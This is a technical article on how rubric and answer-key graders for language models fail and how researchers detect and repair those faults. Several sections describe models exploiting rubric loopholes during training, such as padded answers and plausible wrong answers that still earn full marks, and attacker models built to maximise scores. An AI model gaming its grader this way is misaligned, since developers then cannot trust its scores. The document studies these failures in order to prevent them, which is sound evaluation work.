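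The coverage figures have a similar weakness. Rubrics by Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly old model, covered 86% of the philosophers' points on average, slightly more than those by Gemini 2.5 Pro. It seems easier to list relevant considerations than to use them well in an argument. Because Zhu and Lazar compared philosophers with models, their results don't show how much two philosophers would disagree. Measuring that would require having several philosophers independently write rubrics for the same dilemmas, then comparing how those rubrics rank the same answers.

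### When strictness is right

A strict key is cheap to use, marks the same answer the same way every time, and produces results that are hard for a developer whose model fails to dispute. But its errors are also repeated, so they don't average out over many questions. If two models each solve 80% of the problems, and the key rejects a tenth of one model's correct answers because of its notation, they score 80% and 72%, and asking more questions will make this false difference look more certain.

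A strict key can still be better than a language model judge. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that such judges can be more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but are easier for a model to exploit during training. It recommends rules wherever they rarely make either kind of mistake. Rules suit multiple-choice questions and whole-number answers because a correct answer has few possible forms.

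Strict grading is right when the prompt asks for it, as with exact JSON keys. But graders can reject valid answers when their requirements differ from the prompt's. Anthropic mentions Terminal-Bench tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests checked only one location. METR found tasks in its own benchmark that asked agents to reach a certain score, but the grader required them to exceed it, so a model that stopped at the target failed while models that ignored the target got better marks.

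One sentence in the prompt would fix most of these cases.

| What the grader requires | What the prompt could say |
|---|---|
| A number that matches the key to two decimal places | "Give the accuracy as a percentage, rounded to two decimal places." |
| A script in a particular place | "Save the script as /work/run.py." |
| A score above the target | "The score must be higher than 0.90. Exactly 0.90 fails." |
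| No guessing | "A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1, and 'I don't know' earns 0." |

Anthropic recommends that the task description make clear everything the grader checks. This works well for formats, file names and scoring rules, but not for methods and ideas. Telling a model to use the pigeonhole principle gives away part of the proof, and listing the considerations in a moral dilemma completes much of the task for it. If such a requirement has to stay out of the prompt, the author should make sure that an answer can get full marks without meeting it.

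## How can a faulty criterion be detected by testing it on answers?

The simplest way to find out whether a hidden requirement keeps good answers from getting full marks is to write a good answer that doesn't meet it and grade that answer. Other faults can be found by grading answers whose relative quality is already clear and looking for scores that don't match it.

### Changing one thing at a time

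The most direct test is to score pairs of answers that differ in one respect. The two scores should differ if the answers differ in correctness, but not if they differ only in an optional style or in which correct method they use. The table applies the duplicate-removal rubric to three such pairs. In the table, "the loop" is the standard solution, which keeps a set of the items already seen.

| What changes | First answer | Second answer | Score out of 10 | Should the score change? |
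|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` | The same code with a docstring, and the running time under a heading | 3 → 7 | No |
| Method | The loop | `list(dict.fromkeys(xs))` | 6 → 3 | No |
| Correctness | The loop | `list(set(xs))` | 6 → 3 | Yes |

An answer loses exactly as many marks for replacing the loop with an equally correct method as for replacing it with a wrong one. The author can find the cause by comparing the verdicts on each criterion. In the method pair, only the verdict on "Uses a set" changes.

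This test works only if the rubric's writer knows a second correct method, and whoever wrote this rubric probably never thought of the dictionary. An easy way to collect alternatives is to have several models solve the task without seeing the rubric, though they may all miss an unusual one.

*Rubrics on Trial* (2026) applied a harder version of the style test to model-written rubrics. The better answer was always concise, while the worse one was concise, detailed, or detailed with markdown. The rubrics generally picked the better answer less often when the worse one was longer or had more formatting, especially on chat and safety questions.

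Pairs can also expose a judge whose verdicts barely depend on the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had a small model write two answers for each of about 500 HealthBench criteria, one to meet the criterion and one to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the expected opposite verdicts on only 37.7% of the pairs. When the team kept the answer and reversed the criterion, the verdict changed in 16.8% of cases for answers by one model and 32.2% for answers by another.

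The design may explain part of the second result. If a criterion requires the correct dose and its reverse requires a wrong one, an answer that gives no dose fails both. The judge is also small and dates from 2024, so a current one would probably do better. Still, it's worth testing a judge on a few such pairs before concluding that the rubric is at fault.

### Edits that should and shouldn't matter

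Good pairs take time to write, but a program or a language model can make simple edits to thousands of answers. Some of these edits should not change the score. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) edited students' answers and found that paraphrasing hardly affected the grader's accuracy, while replacing words with synonyms hurt it most. But some synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, which gave the grader a reason to mark the answer wrong. Someone therefore has to check the edited answers for such errors.

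Testers can also edit the rubric. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) reworded criteria and reversed their order, and found that these changes most affected grading methods that depend directly on the rubric's wording.

Even a minor rule in the grading software can change a model's score. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) regraded identical answers to questions about images, changing only the rule for cases where the grader can't tell which option a model chose. Accuracy changed by up to 22 percentage points on one benchmark, but stayed the same for three models that always gave a clear letter.

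Other edits should lower the score. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness*, damaged answers from HealthBench and from WildBench, a benchmark of general requests, by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences at random, or adding irrelevant ones. Reversals lowered scores sharply: the slope of the score against the share of altered sentences was about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text had much less effect. The team often had to alter more than 35% of the sentences before the score fell by a quarter.

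That is unsurprising for HealthBench, where most of the weight is on presence criteria. Adding filler doesn't remove the facts that earned the marks.

Deleting passages from an answer can show whether a criterion measures what it is supposed to. *RubricAtlas* (2026), which grades research reports on how well they answer a set of questions, took 30 reports and deleted every passage that answered one of the questions. With one judge, the score for that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21, while scores for questions with no deleted passages changed by an average of 0.033, compared with 0.025 when the same judge regraded the unedited reports. Without regrading the unedited reports, a developer could mistake the judge's ordinary variation for an effect of the edit.

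Adding 40% irrelevant text to the reports did not detectably raise or lower their scores, although with 30 reports the researchers could rule out only gains above about 3 points. The lack of a detectable penalty is less reassuring than the lack of a gain, because irrelevant text makes reports worse for readers.

### Bad answers built to get full marks

An author can also look for loopholes by trying to cheat the rubric. *Rubricon* asks a language model for the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. For the duplicate-removal rubric, one such answer, the loop with a docstring and the wrong running time under its heading, scores 10/10.

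*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a separate check, in which a language model has to confirm that the answer contains a defect that substantially lowers its quality. In one example, the answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and it gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name.

Rubrics seem to improve more when a model writes out bad answers than when it only describes possible defects. Accuracy at picking the better of two answers was 70.1% with rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. It rose to 71.7% when the model revised the rubrics after only describing possible defects, and to 77.1% when it had to write and confirm each bad answer. On a set of difficult chat questions, revisions based only on described defects lowered accuracy from 74.7% to 69.1%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the revised rubrics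 penalized valid answers.

Bad answers are easier to recognize when no confident answer can be right. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, collected 169 tasks in which a question demands a conclusion that the supplied documents can't support. Their test has four steps:

1. A model writes a rubric from the question and documents, without being told that the task is impossible.
2. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer to get the highest possible score.
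3. A judge uses the rubric to score that answer and an honest one.
4. A checking model compares the attacker's answer with a list of what the documents do and don't support.

The rubric fails if the attacker's answer violates the list and scores at least as high as the honest one. One task is to give an exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the documents report no trials on preventing infection. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model gave 20 points for answering "0.0%", as if a lack of trials meant that the drug could not work. The attacker gave that figure and scored 100 out of 100, while the honest answer, that the documents don't support any estimate, scored 36.

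On 150 of the tasks, rubrics written by eleven models failed between 8% and 26% of the time. These rates depend heavily on which model does the checking. For 45 difficult tasks, Qin and colleagues had different models check the same rubrics, answers and scores. The failure rate was 33.3% with Claude Opus 5, 66.7% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 75.6% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The test is therefore more useful for finding rubrics to fix than for estimating how many are faulty.

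A rubric's passing is also weak evidence that the next rubric from the same model will pass. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics for each of the 45 difficult tasks, and on 27 of the tasks some of its rubrics failed while others passed.

A rubric could pass the impossible tasks by rewarding every refusal to answer, so the team added 48 answerable questions. Rubrics written by three models ranked the correct answer above both a needless refusal and a confident wrong answer in all 144 cases. But a crude rubric that rewards decisive answers and penalizes hedging also made no mistakes on these questions, and it failed on 64% of the difficult impossible tasks. So the answerable questions catch only very bad rubrics.

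A rubric that fails on answers written to exploit it may still work for choosing among a few ordinary answers. In a small trial, a model wrote five ordinary answers to each of 18 difficult tasks. On 13 of the tasks, at least one answer was honest, and on all 13 the rubric gave its top score to an honest answer.

### Grading with and without the rubric

A developer can have a judge compare the same two answers twice, once with the rubric and once without, then read the cases where the verdicts differ. Mahmoud and colleagues used this method to show that a trained model's medical answers could win with the rubric and lose without it.

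Under the duplicate-removal rubric, `list(set(xs))` with a docstring and heading scores higher than the bare dictionary answer, but a judge who runs both programs without the rubric should prefer the dictionary answer. The rubric's author should then inspect the criteria that put the wrong answer ahead. If the same criteria keep causing such disagreements, the author should check those first.

The rubric is sometimes right, since a judge without one may prefer markdown or lack specialist knowledge that the rubric supplies. But in *C2*, low-quality rubrics could make a judge less accurate than it was without any rubric. A judge based on Qwen3-8B picked the better answer 73% of the time when nine in ten of its rubrics were good, and 52% when nine in ten were poor.

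This comparison won't reveal a fault that both grading methods miss. For example, if no criterion covers drug doses and the judge doesn't know the correct dose, the two verdicts on an answer that gives a dangerous dose will probably agree.

### When strong models contradict the answer key

When strong models agree on an answer that differs from the answer key, the key may be wrong. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) describes a December 2026 study of MMLU, a popular set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Liang Yue and Eric Vance ran 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of the questions. On 69 of them, all 12 models chose the same answer, and it differed from the key. The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right in 61 of the 63.

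One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system from China. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models answered that only net exports fall, which is correct because GDP counts the purchase as spending and then subtracts it as an import.

Nearly every flag was right, but the method missed many errors. Experts had corrected 85 of these keys in an earlier review, and in only 34 of those cases did all 12 models give answers that differed from the old key. The 63 wrong keys are 1.2% of the questions that Yue and Vance tested, while *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which presents the earlier review, estimates that 6.49% of all MMLU questions contain errors, counting unclear questions as well as wrong keys.

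Correcting the 63 keys can't change how the 12 models rank, because all of them gave the same answers to those questions. Each would gain 61 marks, or 1.1 percentage points. Only errors in questions that the models answer differently can distort the ranking.

*From Small to Large* (2026) audited 612 medical questions, including some of this kind. Claude Opus 5.5 looked for faulty keys, and a second reviewer tried to defend each key Claude flagged. The table shows how many objections survived.

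| Questions | Number audited | Objections that survived |
|---|---|---|
| All twelve models missed | 107 | 65 (61%) |
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 60 (13%) |
| All twelve models got right | 60 | 0 |

Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed their ranking. The audit found no faulty questions among those that all twelve models got right, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because the auditor is also a language model and may well repeat a mistake shared by the answer key and all twelve models.

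When answers are free text, reviewers can look for valid answers missing from the key by checking the "wrong" answers that recur. In *The Shared Word* (2026), models gave 18,866 different answers to Dutch word puzzles that were marked wrong, too many to review. The researchers read every unreviewed answer that occurred at least six times, added the valid ones to the key and rescored every model. Checking only a few models' mistakes would have given those models an unfair advantage. For a rubric, reviewers can read the criteria that strong models repeatedly fail, much as OpenAI chose SWE-bench tasks to audit.

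### The self-internalization gap

During training, a developer may want a warning that doesn't require another judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, which uses only the trained model's own probabilities. The model normally sees the question but not the rubric. For this test, they showed it the rubric as well and had it write ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then calculated how probable the model found those same answers with the rubric in view and without it:

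gap = average of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

Here ℓ is the answer's average log-probability per token. The gap is normally negative because the model was given the rubric when it wrote the answers. A gap of −0.5 means that a typical token is about 61% as likely without the rubric as with it (e^−0.5 ≈ 0.61). As the model learns to write as if it had been given the rubric, the gap moves towards zero.

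In each of the four main training runs, the gap's correlation with the reference score was between 0.91 and 0.97. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, the gap stopped closing partway through, while the judge's scores kept rising until the end or close to it. In every run, the gap was nearest zero within 100 steps of the reference score's peak, so a developer could have used it to decide roughly when to stop training. But high correlations are easier to get when both quantities improve for much of the training.

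The gap doesn't show which criterion is faulty or which verdicts were wrong. It can also narrow when the rubric is bad, because it measures only how well the model has learned to write what the rubric rewards. In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end, yet judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Graders with the same blind spots

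Most of these tests rely on a language model to confirm a defect or choose the better answer. Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes. If three models each miss 10% of faults, the share missed by all three is 0.1% when their misses are independent, but 10% when they all miss the same faults.

Models share many mistakes. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) tested three models on diagnosing why school pupils were struggling in maths tutoring sessions. Kappa was 0.76 to 0.78 between the models, but only 0.52 to 0.60 between the models and the human consensus. A majority vote of the three reached 0.57, no better than the best single model. The task was hard for people too, since the two human raters agreed at only about 0.59 before they discussed their differences. But a developer who saw only the models' agreement would have overestimated how well they matched human judgement.

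Models from different companies can make the same errors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge made errors on much the same claims (kappa 0.78). *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found that when two models both contradicted the answer key on a question about an image, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, compared with 26% to 27% by chance. The key was probably wrong on some of those questions, but shared mistakes by the models would produce the same pattern.

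A model that writes a new answer key can also favor answers from models in its own family. When Llama-3.1-70B rebuilt the answer keys for *Knowing Without Naming* (2026), the new English keys accepted the most common answer to between 9% and 28% of the questions that a model had originally failed. The share was highest for Llama models.

Agreement shows that graders are consistent, but showing that they are right takes evidence from outside the group. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), 13% to 22% of medical answers were wrong according to the key even though all eight candidates had agreed on them. Telling the model to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous answers. Showing it documents with counter-evidence overturned 14% to 26.5% of the wrong ones and only 3.3% to 5.5% of the correct ones.

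Running a program or consulting an expert can provide such evidence, and so can planting a known fault. Aich and colleagues planted faults to test measures based on a rubric's text. Wang and colleagues planted them in training. Because they knew which feature earned the undeserved bonus, they could estimate the training step at which the model began to exploit it. They used that estimate to check an AI agent that searched the training records for signs of exploitation. A test that misses a planted fault is unlikely to be reliable, though planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

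| Test | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that differ only in style or method | Marks for optional style; rejection of a valid method | Styles and methods that nobody tried |
| Small edits to answers or rubrics | Unstable verdicts; errors and padding that cost no marks | Rejection of good answers that take an unfamiliar approach |
| Bad answers built to score well | Missing criteria and loopholes | False rejection; loopholes the attacker doesn't find |
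| Grading with and without the rubric | Criteria that may be overriding a sound judgement | Faults that both ways of grading overlook |
| Comparing strong models with the key | Wrong keys and missing alternatives | Errors that the models share with the key; most errors on which the models disagree |
| Self-internalization gap | When training with a weak judge has stopped helping | Which criterion is at fault; faults in the rubric itself |

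## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

An author who knows that the criterion "Uses a set" rejects correct code can delete that criterion in seconds. But developers who train models have thousands of rubrics and can't check every criterion by hand, so most repairs that researchers have tested are automatic. Nearly all were designed to stop false credit, and some make false rejection worse.

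### Adding and removing criteria

The *Rubricon* team has GPT-5.1 write five draft rubrics for each prompt. To choose among them, they collect five answers from a strong model and three from a weak one, and compute an edge for every criterion:

edge = (share of strong answers that meet it) − (share of weak answers that meet it)

The team keeps the draft with the highest average edge. A language model then adds criteria for instructions the draft overlooks, for defects in deliberately bad answers, and for omissions in answers meant to be complete. Finally, the team removes any criterion with an edge below −0.10, and any that an evasive or weak answer could meet.

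Suppose the weak model always removes duplicates with the standard loop, and three of the five strong answers use a dictionary. "Uses a set" then has an edge of 0.4 − 1 = −0.6, so the team would remove it. If all eight answers use the loop, the edge is zero and the criterion stays. Pruning can therefore correct a false rejection, but only if the rejected method appears among the few sampled answers.

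Two rounds of adding and pruning criteria brought the rubrics' rankings of answers closer to those of expert-written rubrics, raising the average rank correlation over four benchmarks from 0.364 to 0.428. The best competing method reached 0.393. Pooling all five drafts reached 0.402, but used 103 criteria per prompt instead of 32. Agreement with expert rubrics is an imperfect goal, because it can also increase when generated rubrics reproduce the experts' overly strict criteria. The refined rubrics were only slightly better at predicting which of two answers people preferred, with 59.8% accuracy compared with 59.3% for rubrics written by a coding agent with no prescribed method.

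The team also trained Qwen3.5-9B on health questions. On physicians' criteria, the model scored 0.739 when trained with the *Rubricon* rubrics and 0.708 when trained with the best competitor's rubrics.

Choosing a draft takes a lot of compute, roughly 2,500 judge calls per prompt. The five drafts have about 103 criteria in total, and the judge gives three verdicts on each of eight answers for every criterion. The finished rubric also has more than one and a half times as many criteria as the chosen draft, so every later answer takes more compute to grade.

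Pruning can also remove useful criteria. In one example, where a user's friend has eaten peanuts and is struggling to breathe, the team's method removed "Does not reassure the user that the situation can safely be managed at home". It removed this and several other absence criteria because an answer that says very little can meet them. Rubrics already tend to have too few absence criteria, and an answer that gives the right instructions but adds false reassurance may now lose no marks for it. In this case, the pruned rubric's ranking of eight test answers was still much closer to that of the physicians' rubric than the original draft's was (0.925 against 0.613).

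### Rewriting criteria that bad answers exploit

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang and colleagues start with bad answers from their attacking model that received full marks. A second model rewrites the criteria that let the bad answer through. The team accepts the new rubric only if the bad answer now fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change.

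The rubrics improved without getting much longer. On JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct, the average rubric grew from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. The gain in accuracy varied widely with the model that wrote and repaired the rubrics. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1.

The repaired rubrics were also better for training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 28.9% on AlpacaEval before training, 30.2% after training with unrepaired rubrics, and 33.6% after training with repaired ones. Because that measure corrects for length, longer answers are unlikely to explain the gain.

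This repair would fix only part of the duplicate-removal rubric. If an attack stated the wrong running time, the repair would make the rubric require the right one. But the criterion "Uses a set" could remain after every round. An attack counts only if the answer meets every criterion, so all successful attacks use a set, and the dictionary answer is never among them. The team's instructions tell the model that drafts the rubric not to exclude alternative correct answers, but the attacks don't test whether it followed them.

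Yang and colleagues acknowledge two other weaknesses. The repeated model calls are expensive, though a developer runs them only once per rubric. Any mistake by the model that confirms defects ends up in the rubric.

### Testing whether a criterion is necessary

*Rubrics on Trial* describes a more direct remedy for false rejection. To test a proposed criterion, a model writes the best answer it can that breaks the criterion but meets all the others. The model then makes the smallest edit needed to meet that criterion too. The criterion enters the rubric only if a judge prefers the edited version.

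The method requires a criterion to pass two comparisons, one with an edited answer and one with a fresh answer, because the edited answer alone can make a faulty criterion seem useful. Suppose the question is which of 21, 27 and 29 is prime, and the proposed criterion is "Check the options in at least two separate reasoning steps." If the model deletes the steps from an answer that meets this criterion, only "29" is left, which looks worse. But a fresh answer that says 29 is the only option not divisible by 3 would be just as good as the original, even though it breaks the criterion.

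For "Uses a set", the fresh answer could be the dictionary solution. Adding a set would not improve it, so the criterion would fail the test. The test depends on the judge's preferences, so the docstring criterion might pass if the judge favors docstrings. The test also goes wrong if the model can't produce a second method, because its best attempt at breaking the criterion will be poor and the criterion will wrongly appear necessary.

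In a supporting experiment, the researchers added a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics and had models choose between the original and damaged versions. On HealthBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose the original 40% of the time when it compared the rubrics' text, and 91% when it compared answers written to fit each rubric. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the original 15% and 76% of the time, respectively. These results are good evidence for judging rubrics by the answers they produce, though they don't isolate the benefit of starting with a fresh alternative.

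### Criteria that must all hold

When a score is the sum of points for each criterion, an answer can make up for missing a hard criterion by meeting easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reduces this problem by sorting the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's full weight if it meets every criterion in the group, and nothing otherwise.

Suppose the duplicate-removal rubric has one group for the code (correct output and use of a set, six points) and one for presentation (docstring and running time, four points). The last column of the table shows a narrower rule, which adds up the points as usual but gives zero to any answer with the wrong output.

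| Answer | Correct? | Points added up | All-must-hold groups | Zero if the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, code only | Yes | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Dictionary, code only | Yes | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dictionary with docstring and running time | Yes | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| `list(set(xs))`, code only | No | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| `list(set(xs))` with docstring and running time | No | 7 | 4 | 0 |

Under the ordinary sum, the wrong answer with a docstring and running time beats the bare loop by 7 to 6. Grouping reverses this, because using a set earns points only if the output is right. But the bare dictionary answer falls from 3 to 0, because failing one overly strict criterion also loses it the points for correct output. The narrower rule blocks the wrong answers and leaves the dictionary answer at 3, but an author must identify the one criterion that is essential.

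When a group of criteria earns credit only if all of them pass, good answers lose more marks as the groups get larger. Suppose a medical rubric has 30 equally weighted criteria, and each wrongly fails 5% of good answers, independently of the others. Good answers average 95% if each criterion is scored separately, but only about 74% (0.95⁶) if the criteria are scored in five all-or-nothing groups of six.

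Grouping also changes what a model gains by improving. Raising the chance of meeting one criterion now pays

(weight of its group) × (chance of meeting all the others in the group)

If a group has four criteria worth one point each, scores only when all four are met, and the model independently meets each of the other three half the time, the expected gain from meeting the fourth is 4 × 1/8 = 0.5 points, half of what it would be under addition. If the model meets each of the others 95% of the time, the expected gain is about 3.4 points. Finishing a nearly complete group therefore earns more than collecting scattered points.

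To test this, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
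|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Points added up, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-must-hold groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |

A failure clause names something that voids the whole group, such as delaying urgent care. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer barely changed the summed score (+0.3 points) but lowered the score with the rewritten groups by 5.8 points.

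Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while shorter answers recovered almost none. Even the best version stayed far below the untrained model. Points still add up across groups, and the trained model's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training. In science, grouping criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while the rewritten groups recovered 7.5.

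The all-or-nothing rule may not be necessary. A version with four levels of credit per group did about as well (35.1 for coverage and 36.3 for appropriateness), as did a single score for the whole list. Partial credit would reduce the penalty for a valid answer that fails one overly strict criterion, so it seems safer when an author isn't sure about every criterion.

### Hiding part of the rubric during training

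A shortcut is easier to learn if it earns the same marks at every training step. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues hide a random part of each rubric at every step and score all sixteen answers to a prompt on the remaining criteria. This takes one line of code and no extra judge calls. The table shows the average score from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the stronger judge, late in training.

| Model and subject | Nothing hidden | About 30% hidden | About 50% hidden |
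|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, medicine | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 8B, science | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B, medicine | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| 4B, science | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B, medicine | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 1.7B, science | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Hiding 60% of the rubric lowered the 8B model's medical score to 27.7, possibly because the rest covered too little of what makes a good answer.

Hiding part of the rubric slows the decline but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8B model fell 21.5 points from its peak with nothing hidden and 16.4 points from a similar peak with half the rubric hidden. A developer who stopped the ordinary 8B medical run at its peak would score 31.2, better than the late average of 30.1 with half the rubric hidden. But finding the peak requires regular checks by a stronger judge, which cost about 20 times as much per token in this study.

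Every result comes from a single run except the one for the 4B medical model with half the rubric hidden. Its first run scored 26.2 and its second scored 23.1, no better than the 23.2 with nothing hidden. The medical gains could therefore be mostly due to chance. The science gains are more convincing because they are generally larger and appear at all three model sizes.

Rubrics often state one requirement twice, so hiding one copy may achieve little. If each copy independently has a 50% chance of being hidden, at least one remains 75% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried hiding similar criteria together, which lowers this chance to 50%. Late scores were 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than when they hid criteria separately.

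Hiding criteria at random can't correct a bad criterion, because on average it reduces the influence of good and bad criteria alike. In the duplicate-removal rubric, the wrong answer that includes a docstring and running time still scores higher than the dictionary answer that includes neither, no matter which criterion we hide.

### Rubrics that change with the model

A developer can also add criteria as the model develops new habits. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, compared answers from the model in training with answers from an earlier version of it. At each step, o3-mini used the differences in eight such pairs per prompt to write about eight new criteria, which were added to the 10 to 18 that people had written. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did up to 8% better when trained this way than when trained with the human-written rubrics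 alone.

The researchers also prove that the error in the training signal is at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes the existing criteria are right, so the method corrects for missing criteria but leaves faulty ones, such as "Uses a set", in place.

New criteria can be wrong too. In one of the team's examples, the question is how to test for carbon dioxide, and the answer is that the gas turns limewater milky. The team gives "This reaction is specific to CO2" as a desirable detail that the original rubric fails to reward. But sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a criterion based on that sentence would reward a false claim.

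*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) revises existing criteria between stages of training. To show how loosely judges apply criteria, Fan and Yoon first took 1,000 answers that had earned a mark for some criterion and deleted everything that met it. GPT-4o-mini still gave the mark 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. In their method, the judge therefore scores whether the answer satisfies the criterion, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. Only the lowest of these scores counts.

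After each stage, a language model proposes a clearer wording for a criterion. Fan and Yoon accept the new wording only if it brings verdicts on held-out answers closer to those of a reference panel and a separate review finds that the requirement hasn't changed. They also give more weight to the types of criteria that the model often fails.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 points higher with *MetaRubric* than with the standard training method and a fixed judge. Much of this gain may not depend on the revisions, because the best alternative training algorithm came within 0.2 to 1.8 points of *MetaRubric* for each of the three models tested.

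Training with only the final rubric from *MetaRubric* gave little of the method's original improvement. On HealthBench-Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after standard training with a fixed judge, and 13.0 with *MetaRubric*. When Fan and Yoon trained it again using only the final rubric, it scored 9.0. They suggest that the sequence of changes to the rubric matters, because a rubric suited to the mistakes a model makes late in training may be a poor guide at the start. If so, the repair would be hard to reuse, since each new model would need its own revisions. Each setting had only one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

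### Edits that pass the checks and still do harm

Any change to a rubric's wording can shift verdicts that nobody meant to change. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) found that natural-looking rubric edits could preserve a judge's benchmark performance while lowering its accuracy in another domain by up to 27.9%. Models trained on data labeled by the affected judges acquired the same bias.

An author might change the criterion "Gives clear advice" to "Gives one definite recommendation". On questions with a settled answer, judges may agree more and rank answers just as well. On questions where the evidence is divided, the new wording favours overconfident answers. A benchmark with only settled questions would not reveal the problem.

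With all the automatic rewriting described above, a repair that catches one bad answer, or improves agreement on a few held-out answers, may make grading worse on other answers. Regrading a stored set of answers from every subject after each edit would help, if the developer checks the worst result as well as the average. This requires more judge calls, and someone has to determine which stored answers are good.

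### Precise criteria and narrow ones

Many repairs make criteria more precise, so that two graders reach the same verdict. But a more precise criterion can rule out more good answers. In Fan and Yoon's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule varies by region. The criterion "Considers the patient's location" is loose enough that a grader could give marks to an answer that merely mentions regional differences. "Asks for the patient's location" prevents this, but it also excludes an answer that doesn't need to ask because it gives the schedule for each region.

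An author can often avoid the problem by being precise about the result and leaving the method open.

| Criterion | Would graders agree? | Does it accept both the loop and the dictionary? |
|---|---|---|
| "Removes duplicates efficiently" | Not always | Depends on the grader |
| "Uses a set" | Yes | No |
| "Processes 100,000 different items in under a second" | Yes, if they run the code | Yes |

The time limit still needs a reason. Aich and colleagues count false precision as a fault, and a one-second limit on huge lists would reject slower code that is adequate for someone with ten items.

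Open-ended work rarely has a result that a program can test. For law exams, Nagl proposes giving alternative answers separate marking paths and judging later steps against the student's own earlier decision. If a student wrongly finds that a delivery was one week late instead of two, but correctly works out the damages for one week, the student loses marks only for the first mistake. This addresses false rejection directly, but it takes up the examiner's time, and an alternative that the examiner didn't foresee still has no path.

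Evidence on false rejection is scarce because the usual measures combine it with false credit. Suppose a repair corrects the verdict on ten of 100 pairs of answers by catching bad answers, but makes four other verdicts wrong by rejecting valid ones. Accuracy rises by six points, which hides the four new false rejections. To count them, researchers would need to grade a set of correct answers that use different methods, both before and after the repair. The main results for *Rubricon*, *Rubric Armor*, *Rubric Dropout* and *MetaRubric* include no such count, so they can't show whether these repairs make rubrics fairer to valid answers.

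## Is overall judgement a better grader than a list of criteria?

A developer could drop the rubric and have a judge rate each answer as a whole or pick the better of two. The developer would then not have to choose criteria in advance, such as whether a program uses a set. But if the judge preferred the wrong program, the developer would have no criterion to correct.

### What a list adds

The main practical argument for a rubric is that evaluators can find the faulty criterion. Nagl points out that a preference alone also gives the answer's writer no feedback, and no grade that stays valid when the other answers change.

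A rubric can also supply knowledge that the judge lacks. *RubricBench* (2026) tested the same judges on difficult pairs of answers without a rubric, with rubrics they generated, and with human-written rubrics.

| Judge | No rubric | Self-generated rubric | Human-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% |

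Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini did worse than guessing, which suggests that in many of these pairs the worse answer looks better at first. Human-written rubrics might help much less on ordinary pairs.

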